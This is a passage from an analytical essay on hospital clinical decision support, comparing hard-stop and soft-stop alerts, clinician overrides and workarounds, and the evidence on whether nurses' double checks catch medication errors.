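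Alerts can also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months, excluding those for allergies and drug interactions. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent reminded doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but it also appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff took no action on 99% of its 303,166 appearances. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and could appear because of an old diagnosis of depression in a patient admitted for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time, which is worrying because it may teach them to ignore suicide warnings.

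An alert can become a nuisance without any change to its code. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about patients who lacked the right infection precautions. The technical team found no logical error, but the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert no longer suited how staff worked. Other alerts are hard to remove even when they annoy staff, because hospitals use them to satisfy regulators. Hospitals used four of the eight most overridden alerts that were stable over the period this way.

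### Does removing bad alerts make clinicians heed the rest?

A falling override rate doesn't by itself show how often clinicians are right to override. If clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that everyone ignored, they then override 40 of 50. The rate falls from 90% to 80%, although nobody has become more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after a hospital dropped irrelevant alerts, but also a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

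A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drug combinations. Nine Dutch intensive care units took part in a randomised trial of software that warned only about high-risk interactions. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, puts the fall at 12 to 14% among 9,887 patients. It adds that staff properly monitored more of the remaining combinations and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

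Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, so the overall result combines the effect of removing bad alerts in those units with that of introducing good ones in the other four. It still supports using a short list of serious warnings rather than a long list of all possible warnings. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* similarly found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted alerts reduce errors and injuries.

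However, removing poor alerts does not prevent all wrong overrides. The primary care practices had already removed many poor interaction alerts, but the clinicians who overrode alerts most often were still wrong about a third of the time.

### What overrides can tell a hospital about blocking

These figures are a strong argument against blocking whole classes of orders. Going by the Harvard sample, a hospital that made every allergy alert an absolute hard stop would block about 24 right orders for each wrong one. Even the most serious allergy alerts include many false alarms. Poly and colleagues list a study of alerts in which the prescribed drug exactly matched one recorded as causing anaphylaxis. Reviewers approved 84% of the overrides in hospital and all of those in outpatient care. The Saudi hospitals require a second signature for such orders, so the right ones can still go ahead.

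Advocates of hard stops can reply that an average counts a harmless mistake and a fatal one equally. Their argument requires only that a few kinds of order are nearly always wrong, and a review of a small sample will probably miss those orders. If one override in 1,000 would kill the patient, a random sample of 250 would have a 78% chance of containing no fatal overrides, but the full set of allergy overrides in the Harvard study would contain about 128.

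The most dangerous orders may also be missing from the data, because researchers can review an override only where the software allows one. In the primary care study, the software blocked life-threatening interactions until the prescriber stopped one of the drugs. The 68% figure therefore cannot show whether those blocks were justified, and neither side can settle that question without looking at what happens when clinicians can no longer override.

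Before a hospital blocks an order, it should therefore review past overrides of the warning for that order. For daily methotrexate in patients with no recorded cancer, there may be only a few dozen overrides in several years, so a pharmacist could read every one. If some were right, the hospital will also learn which exceptions the block needs.

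## What hard stops have done to orders and to patients

Past overrides show which orders a block would have stopped, but not how doctors would respond to it. They might change the order, phone the pharmacy, find a way round the block or forget about the drug. Researchers can only find out by switching a block on and following the patients. The best-known attempt began in Philadelphia in 2006, and an ethics board ended it early.

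### The Philadelphia trial

Strom and colleagues tested a block on combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco received as Septra. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania were already phoning doctors who ordered the two together, but some kept ordering the combination (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

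The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training, into two groups. For one group, the phone calls continued. For the other, the software refused the order and displayed a notice that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Doctors could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. They used the second option for only seven alerts, so the block was mostly a second-signature override.

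The final analysis covered 1,971 clinicians. The counts below come from Strom and Schinnar and from HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. In the phone-call group, "alert" means an order that would have triggered the block.

| | Block | Phone calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Patients whose orders set off an alert | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

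With the block, the share of alerts followed by a reorder of the drug fell by half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar describe the clinicians who met the block as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The trial counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That included doctors who meant to phone the pharmacy and forgot, as well as those who chose a safer antibiotic. Some of the failures are also doubtful, because the notice told doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, and a doctor who did so and then reordered the warfarin may have counted as a failure. Of the 83 reorders in the blocked group, 78 were for warfarin.

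In monthly checks, the researchers found four patients in all whom the block had kept from a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, should have received it to prevent an infection but didn't. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

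The ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, less than a month before it was due to finish. Its members had originally been so sure the block would work that they questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the doctors without it.

### One delay for every 21 orders stopped

Doctors who met the block gave up the drug after 111 of 194 alerts. At the other doctors' rate, they would have given it up after about 26, so the block stopped about 85 more orders. There were four recorded delays, or about one for every 21 extra orders stopped.

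Counting patients instead of orders makes the block look riskier. The 52 patients set off nearly four alerts each on average, and four patients, or one in 13, had a delay. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 50 to nearly one in five.

The trial did not measure how much bleeding the block prevented, so it cannot show whether those delays were worth it. It was also too small to detect a difference in bleeding. If the combination caused one extra serious bleed for every 50 patients who took it, and the block kept all 52 patients from taking it, the block would have prevented about one bleed. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

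David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged that, for the patients whose antibiotic was delayed, going without it was more dangerous than taking it with warfarin. In an editorial reported in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, he pointed out that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year still received both drugs at its hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

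The board was probably right to stop the trial. The block had clearly changed what doctors ordered, so a few more weeks would have added little, while another three-day delay could have killed someone. But the decision doesn't show that the block did more harm than the phone calls. The researchers were looking for delays the block had caused, so we don't know how many patients in the other group also waited for a drug, or how many bled because their doctors went ahead.

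### Would a firmer warning have been enough?

The same group also tried a milder approach at the same hospitals, partly over the same months. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) covers warnings about taking warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. Half of the 1,963 clinicians saw the software's standard passive alert, and the other half saw a new alert that they had to answer. They had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, according to the trial's entry on Veeva, a website that lists clinical trials.

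The extra step made no measurable difference. Clinicians dropped the drug after 25% of the new alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the standard ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, but the plausible range was 0.69 to 2.16, so a modest benefit or a substantial harm remains possible.

The two trials are some evidence that a phone call works and a typed reason doesn't, because they took place in the same hospitals with mostly the same research team. They involved different drugs, though, and doctors may have had better reasons to continue with one than the other.

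Other soft stops have worked. HealthDay (2025) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt of alerts about suicide risk, covering 596 visits by neurology patients. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of cases when a pop-up alert interrupted them, and in 4% when the alert did not interrupt. They could dismiss the pop-up, so much of the benefit of a block may come from the interruption alone.

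The content of a warning also matters. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* describes two randomised trials in which prompts based on each patient's risk of a resistant infection safely reduced the use of broad antibiotics in low-risk patients. A doctor learns something new from a prompt saying that a patient is unlikely to need a broad antibiotic, whereas most doctors already know that combining warfarin and ibuprofen is risky.

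### What the Powers review found

The 2018 review by Emily Powers and colleagues covered 32 studies of hard stops from many areas of medicine. In most of the studies that measured what clinicians did, they more often did what the designers wanted. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured aspects of care delivery, such as the cost of repeat tests, found an improvement. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found one. The improvements included fewer blood clots in injured patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and more ankle fractures detected in urgent care.

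These results probably overstate the benefits of hard stops. Hospitals are more likely to publish a project that worked than one they switched off. Some of the "hard stops" were only boxes that clinicians had to fill in before continuing, without needing anyone's approval. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* gives a reason for caution about such results, because every study of passive alerts in that review reported success but none was a randomised trial.

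Four of the 32 studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one, and the hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, alerts reminded staff to renew orders for physical restraints, and both kinds worked equally well and better than no alert. This makes sense because someone who has merely forgotten a routine task needs little more than a reminder.

None of the four studies compared how often patients were harmed under hard stops and under soft stops. The case for hard stops over soft ones therefore rests almost entirely on what clinicians ordered. That evidence is enough when the blocked order would help no one, but not when some patients need it.

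### Repeat tests at the Cleveland Clinic

Hospital patients often have the same blood test twice in a day because two doctors ordered it independently. The second test rarely helps, and frequent blood draws can make a patient anaemic. The Cleveland Clinic in Ohio listed more than 1,200 tests that patients should not need more than once a day. When a doctor tries to repeat one the same day, the software blocks the order and shows the earlier result if it is ready. The doctor can phone the laboratory, explain why the test is necessary and get a code that lifts the block.

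In *Reducing duplicate testing*, Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) compared this block with an alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The block stopped 92.3% of repeat orders, and the alert stopped 42.6%. The block saved $16.08 each time it fired, compared with $3.52 for the alert.

The two savings figures suggest the comparison was not entirely fair. Dividing each by the share of orders stopped gives about $17 saved per cancelled test with the block and $8 with the alert, so the block must have applied to more expensive tests. The hospitals probably differed too. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* explains that the block runs at the main campus and the dismissible alert at its community hospitals, where the staff mix differs and not every doctor fully uses the order entry system.

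The gap between the block and the dismissible alerts later widened. In 2024 the block appeared 14,952 times, and doctors obtained a code and repeated the test in 107 cases. The dismissible alerts stopped about 15% of repeat orders, and doctors were dismissing a growing share of the alerts. But the alerts appeared far more often, so they prevented more tests in total, 20,086 compared with 14,845 for the block.

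The count of prevented tests may be too high. Physician's Weekly reports that during the first two years many doctors did not read the notice and tried to order the test several times before realising they couldn't. If the clinic counts each attempt as a prevented test, one unnecessary blood test may appear in its figures three or four times.

In those two years, doctors made 414 requests by phone to lift the block, and the laboratory granted every one. The block must therefore have worked because doctors did not think the test was worth a call. A second-signature override can evidently cut orders sharply without any scrutiny from the second person, as long as asking takes some effort. At Henry Ford, by contrast, reviewers refused nearly every request for a urine culture.

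Requiring a call to override a block is reasonable for repeat blood tests, because the doctor usually has the earlier result and loses little by giving up. Procop (2014) looked for harm to patients after the block had stopped 11,790 orders and reported none. The requirement works poorly for drugs, because a busy doctor may put off the call as readily for a patient who needs the drug as for one who doesn't.

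### Blocking tests for *C. difficile*

Most of the recent comparisons concern *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. Some people carry it harmlessly, and the most sensitive test cannot distinguish them from people it has made ill. If a patient who carries the bacterium has diarrhoea from laxatives, a positive result may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. American hospitals must also report positive results and can lose money if they have too many.

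*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of alert at a 652-bed hospital in New York State. Of 89 patients with positive tests, 35 had taken laxatives in the previous two days. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, and for six months a physician contacted every colleague who ignored it. The infection rate, adjusted for the hospital's circumstances, did not change. The hospital then blocked the test completely for patients on laxatives, and the rate fell.

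The hospital used the two designs one after the other, not head-to-head as the paper's title implies, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed to the results. As with the urine cultures, fewer tests also mean fewer recorded infections, even if just as many patients are ill. The share of positive tests stayed about the same while testing fell. If the blocked tests had mostly been for patients without the bacterium, that share should have risen, so the hospital may have stopped finding some real infections along with the harmless cases.

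An absolute block gives no chance to catch these patients. At Henry Ford, an expert could lift a similar block, and 26 of the 248 tests that went ahead were positive (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023, *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*). Some of the patients who tested positive may only have been carriers, but doctors treated all of them.

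*Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that a soft-stop alert introduced at the University of North Carolina's hospital in 2020 also had no effect. In May 2022, managers introduced a hard stop that required doctors to get approval from a specialist in antibiotic use for tests outside the guidelines.

Two other hospitals required approval for every *C. difficile* test. According to *Diagnostic stewardship for Clostridioides difficile testing in an acute care hospital*, the share of completed tests that did not meet the criteria fell from 21% to 7.5%. Recorded infections fell by 13%, from 8.80 to 7.69 per 10,000 patient-days, though this drop could be due to chance. If the number of suitable tests stayed the same, total testing would have fallen by about 15%. Because the two falls are so similar, the approvals probably affected the number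 of infections recorded more than the number of patients infected.

### Delay

Strom thought the delays in Philadelphia probably happened because doctors got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. Once the software had refused an order, the call depended on the doctor remembering to make it. If the software had kept the order on a list in the pharmacy, the pharmacist could have phoned the doctor. Strom suggested simplifying the process and thought hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

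Delays can also occur when software ends a treatment automatically. Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing*, studied hospitals in New South Wales where antibiotic orders expire after five days unless a doctor renews them. Doctors can switch the expiry off, so it is a hard stop only in the loose sense. The researchers compared 100 patients treated for lung infections before the change with 100 treated after it. Treatment became about two days shorter on average, but the hospitals had introduced the whole electronic prescribing system at the same time.

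The automatic stop took effect for 34 of the later patients. Two of them went without treatment that nobody had decided to end, one for 24 hours and the other for 48. Weekend staffing and a computer failure contributed. No harm to either patient was documented. Two in 34 is close to the rate of delays in Philadelphia, even though the software, drugs and country were different.

UMass Memorial Medical Center avoids delays at night by turning off its hard stop on *C. difficile* tests. The stop runs only from 7 am to 5 pm on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week, when doctors can request approval through a group chat (Rader, Philip and colleagues, 2026). A doctor can get around it by ordering an unsuitable test in the evening, but that hardly matters for a stool test. A block on lethal doses would have to stay on at night, because tired staff are at least as likely to make dosing errors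 then.

### Substitution of a worse choice

A doctor who cannot order one drug will often order another, and the second may be worse. Ciprofloxacin and metronidazole, two other common antibiotics, can also strengthen warfarin's effect. If a doctor in Philadelphia had switched to one of them, the switch would have counted as a success in the trial, even though the patient still had a higher risk of bleeding and was perhaps taking a drug that worked less well against the infection.

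The least studied effect of hard stops may be that doctors order a less suitable drug instead. Strom and Schinnar report whether doctors reordered the blocked drug, but not what they ordered in its place. Hospitals could easily check, since the order entry system records every drug a patient receives in the day after a refused order. Because of this risk, the Saudi task force left related drugs out of its allergy block. A block is less likely to cause this problem if it offers a specific alternative, such as weekly methotrexate in place of daily.

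### False entries

When a block depends on what the clinician enters, changing the entry may be the quickest way past it. In one study in the Powers review, the researchers suspected that staff were entering wrong values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In another, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many filled it in the fastest way they could, even when the resulting record contradicted itself.

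A false entry can do more harm than the override it replaces. If a doctor enters a higher weight so that a dose will pass, every later calculation based on that weight may be wrong, and the next doctor has no reason to suspect it. Dismissing a dose warning would have left the patient's true weight in the record. Blocks are therefore safest when they use facts that someone else has recorded for another purpose, such as a laboratory result. Doctors in Philadelphia could lift the block themselves by entering Pneumocystis prevention as the reason, but they did so for fewer than 4% of alerts, so at most a handful gave that reason falsely.

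### Workarounds

Clinicians can also avoid the part of the software that contains the block. One hospital in the Powers review required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they had stopped using the template because of the hard stop.

Ten studies in the review reported how staff felt about hard stops, and three of them found poor acceptance. Where staff accepted them, hospitals had usually involved users in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One team thought its block was popular because it seldom appeared.

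Barcode scanning is the best-known source of workarounds at the bedside. Wristbands get wet or tear, scanners run out of battery, and some drugs arrive without a readable code. Nurses still have to give the drugs on time, so some have kept spare copies of wristbands at the nursing station, scanned several patients' drugs in one batch, or scanned a drug only after giving it.

These habits usually begin as sensible responses to faulty equipment, and barcode scanning has generally reduced errors in spite of them. But when a nurse scans a spare wristband, the scan confirms only that the drug matches the wristband, and the nurse may be standing beside a different patient. The electronic record still shows a correct scan, so managers who rely on it will see full compliance. They can find the problem only by watching on the ward, and if they punish the nurses without replacing the scanners, staff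 will learn to hide the spare wristbands.

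## Does a second person catch what the first one missed?

Reviewers at Henry Ford refused nearly every request to lift a block, while the Cleveland Clinic's laboratory granted every one. Neither result shows whether a second person can recognise a wrong order, because nobody knew beforehand which requests were wrong. The best evidence comes from nursing, where many hospitals require nurses to have a colleague check certain drugs before giving them. Researchers have watched these checks on the wards and planted errors in simulations to see who finds them.

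### Double checks at a children's hospital in Sydney

Hospitals in the United States began double-checking drugs in the 1960s, borrowing the engineering principle of redundancy (Westbrook, 2026, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). In 2016 Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know whether anyone had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's record.

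Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and set out each step in detail. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%) they made a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information during at least one step. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed the mandatory check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or left it unfinished. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.21, so a useful benefit remains possible. The comparison also depends on the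 231 doses without a full check, and nurses may have skipped or cut short those checks because the doses looked simple.

The result was different when checking was optional. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a check (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so a check may still help when the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer.

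Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask a colleague to check, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. A colleague who knows the nurse is unsure has a reason to look carefully. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors anyway. The researchers adjusted for this, but an observational study can't rule it out.

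Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. Across the hospital, mandatory checks used about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

### Finding planted errors

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to double-check the drugs or rely on a single check. They planted two errors, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a wrong vial.

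With a double check, 7 of 21 pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 with a single check. A gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if double checks made no difference. All the pairs asked to double-check noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the others, a difference far too large to be chance. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked without being asked, so the trial may have understated the benefit. Even so, two-thirds of the pairs asked to double-check missed a dosing error that could have harmed a real patient.

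Westbrook's team published another simulation trial in March 2026, with many more planted errors. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same nurses under both conditions. The nurses prepared 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error.

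| Nurses | Errors detected with single checks | Errors detected with independent double checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double checks (plausible range 1 to 21%). The rate rose only among experienced nurses. It fell among newer nurses, but that drop could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that double checks made them worse.

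The newer nurses did better than the experienced nurses when checking alone. They may have followed each step as they had recently learned it, while the experienced nurses relied more on habit. If so, checking with a second person restored some of the care that the experienced nurses had lost through routine.

Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The nurses said they could not do these checks on a busy ward, which fits the 1.0% rate of independent checks that observers had recorded in Sydney.

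### Priming, loafing and deference

A checker who knows the expected answer tends to see that answer, even when it is wrong. Yet in a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a good double check, and three-quarters preferred to check together.

The clearest test of priming comes from outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people to work in pairs and spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who collaborated. Interruptions made no measurable difference. A rail simulation differs greatly from a drug round, but the experiment varied the kind of check while keeping the task the same, which the ward study could not do.

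Priming is hard to remove by rearranging a form. Researchers in Toronto redesigned a checklist for chemotherapy pumps so that the second nurse would copy down the pump's settings before looking at the order. Ten nurses tried both versions. The nurses found 90% of the errors in pump settings with the old checklist and 80% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem, because a nurse who had just copied a wrong number from the pump expected to find it in the order. An approver who works out the dose from scratch avoids this.

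A second problem is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

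The 2026 trial found the same tendency in nurses. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. That figure must describe each nurse individually, because pairs found more errors than single nurses.

Loafing may explain why studies in other industries have also not shown that a second checker helps. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, and tasks such as proofreading. None showed that two people detected errors better than one, though most were only of fair quality.

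Deference to a senior colleague can make a second check worse than none. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* notes that in the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some inexperienced nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced partner talked them out of it. These nurses might have stopped the drug if they had been alone.

Deference also works in the other direction. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior nurse has prepared. Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* described deference to authority, along with reduced responsibility, checking without thinking and lack of time. This evidence is mostly people's accounts of their own work, so it shows that deference happens, but not how many errors get through because of it.

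### What the nuclear industry's formulas add

Engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents have to decide how much a second person reduces that risk. If each of two operators misses one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Engineers call any link between the two failures dependence.

The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which can be used to estimate the share of the first checker's missed errors that a second checker also misses. It has five levels of dependence between the checkers, each with its own formula. In the formulas, N is the share of errors that a checker misses when working alone.

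The table applies them to the 2026 trial. Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so N is 0.337. The trial's researchers did not make this calculation, and it gives only a rough estimate of how much the second nurse added.

| Dependence | Formula | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.34 | 11.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.37 | 12.5% |
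| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.43 | 14.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.67 | 22.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 33.7% |

The pairs in the trial missed 22.3% of the errors, while two fully independent checkers would have missed 11.4%. Dividing 0.223 by 0.337 gives a miss rate of 0.66 for the second checker, very close to the 0.67 for high dependence. The second nurse caught about a third of what the first had missed, whereas an independent colleague would have caught two-thirds.

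Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are versions of a single one:

*second checker's miss rate = a + (1 − a) × N*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for none, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. For the trial, *a* is 49%. It would be about 30% or 70% if the pairs' true detection rate were at one end or the other of the trial's margin of error. Uncertainty about single checks widens this range further.

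The formula also shows why a better checker may not help much. A second checker who misses only 1% of errors when working alone would miss about 6% of the errors the first person missed if dependence is low, and just over 50% if it is high. Her skill can't bring the rate below *a*. A hospital with such a checker would gain more by separating the two checkers than by finding a more expert second one.

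The levels have a weak basis. Yang and Park found no documented technical reason for the handbook's values, and the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Their estimates, from student operators running a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of successive actions. At most 16 students attempted each pair, and the list includes only pairs in which at least one student failed both actions, which pushes the estimates up. These results are a reason to take dependence seriously, but they cannot confirm any particular figure.

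### Other ways to reach the same figure

Social loafing could produce the trial's result even if the nurses missed errors independently of each other. If each nurse missed 47% of errors when working in a pair, instead of 34%, two independent nurses would together miss 22%. Each nurse's detection rate would have to fall by about a fifth, which is roughly what happened to newer nurses in the role of first checker. If both nurses' detection rates fell by only the 10% that Westbrook gives, the pair would miss about 16%, so loafing of that size would explain a little under half of the gap.

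Some errors may also be harder for everyone to catch. Suppose a nurse misses 1% of the easier half of errors and 67% of the harder half. She misses about 34% overall, as in the trial. Two such nurses, working separately and equally hard, would still both miss about 22% of the errors, because nearly all their misses would be in the harder half.

Splitting the results by experience gives a hint about which explanation applies. Experienced nurses missed 36.8% of errors alone and 17.5% with a double check, which implies that the second checker missed about 48% of the errors the first one missed. That is near the value for moderate dependence. Newer nurses missed 27.0% alone and 33.0% with a double check. Dependence can't explain that increase, because even a completely dependent pair misses no more than one person does. Unless the increase was chance, the newer nurses must have checked less carefully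 when they had a partner.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for Douglass and colleagues' dosing error. If one check finds 9% of such errors, two independent checks should find about 17%, but the double-checking pairs found 33%. Only two single-check pairs noticed the error, so the 9% is very uncertain. Many nurses may also not have thought to recalculate the dose until someone told them to double-check, which would mean that an instruction to check can increase attention as well as reduce it.

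Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Individual feedback might reduce loafing, and hiding the first person's answer might reduce priming. Errors that are hard for everyone to spot need a clearer label, a better screen or a block, because a third or fourth checker would mostly miss them too.

### ISMP's defence of selective checks

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. ISMP replied that hospitals should not abandon double checks. By its reading, all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double check. The review gave more weight to statistical significance, which most of the results lacked.

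ISMP has a point, because seven small studies that agree can be more convincing than any one of them. If double checks had no effect, all seven studies would favour them only about 1 time in 128. But that calculation assumes the studies share no bias. Several relied on staff to report their own errors, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study in which a familiar safeguard has no effect.

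The reply's more important point is that most of the studies tested routine checks on many kinds of drugs, and few established whether the checks were independent. ISMP wants hospitals to choose a few points where an error would do the most harm, such as insulin, heparin or opioids given into a vein, and to specify what the second person should look for. It does not recommend double checks for all high-risk drugs or for all children.

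ISMP gives the example of a nurse who recalculates a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. The prescriber, the software, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may already have done this, while nobody has confirmed that the drug is due on this day of the treatment cycle. Having the nurse check the day instead takes no more time and could catch an error that everyone else would miss.

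ISMP also distinguishes errors by their origin. A slip such as a miscalculation starts with one person, and a second person working separately will rarely make the same one, but a confusing label or screen misleads both. The tenfold insulin dose in the invented case is a slip. The San Francisco overdose began with a misleading default unit, and the pharmacist who approved the order was relying on the same software.

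However, ISMP's estimate of the benefit is too optimistic. ISMP writes that a double check can detect up to 95% of errors and so reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from pharmacy studies, where the second person mostly compares a finished product with an order. At the detection rate implied by the 2026 trial, a double check would reduce a 10% error rate only to about 6.6%. In the studies ISMP lists, double checks caught 15% to 100% of errors, depending on the error and how the check was done.

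Some hospitals have stopped requiring the checks. Westbrook cites an American intensive care unit for children that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs, the drugs for which ISMP defends them. Researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay in a study of 4,417 children over 40 months. This is reassuring about common errors, but it can't rule out an increase in rare fatal ones. If the change had killed one child in 2,000, it would probably have caused about two extra deaths, too few to stand out in an intensive care unit.

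A cancer centre in Singapore also ended mandatory checks after staff came to regard them as a "ritualistic chant". It recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. These counts include only reported errors, and without the second nurse there is one fewer person who might notice an error and report it.

In June 2026, a British ethics committee approved a feasibility study of reducing routine double checks, according to ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies. Westbrook and ISMP both want fewer checks. Their main difference is that Westbrook would let the nurse decide which ones remain, while ISMP would have the hospital choose in advance.

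### Can nurses checking doses stand for doctors approving orders?

A second-signature override resembles both the mandatory and the voluntary checks in Sydney. The software requires it, but the doctor decides whether the order is worth asking a second person about. The request also names a specific concern, which most nurses' checks do not.

The Toronto checklist trial suggests that specific instructions matter a great deal. Nurses found 15% of patient identity errors with the old checklist and 80% after the researchers added a line telling them to compare the name and number on the wristband with the drug label. A well-written block notice can direct an approver's attention in the same way, but it may also narrow that attention. An approver who has dealt with an allergy warning might not notice that the dose is also wrong.

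But some of the errors planted in the same trial were in the treatment decision itself, so the order was unsuitable for the patient even though the label and pump might match it. The nurses found none of these in 30 attempts, although the new checklist included the question "does this order make sense to you?" People in the rail simulation also did better at matching information than at analysing it, and approving a blocked order is mostly analysis.

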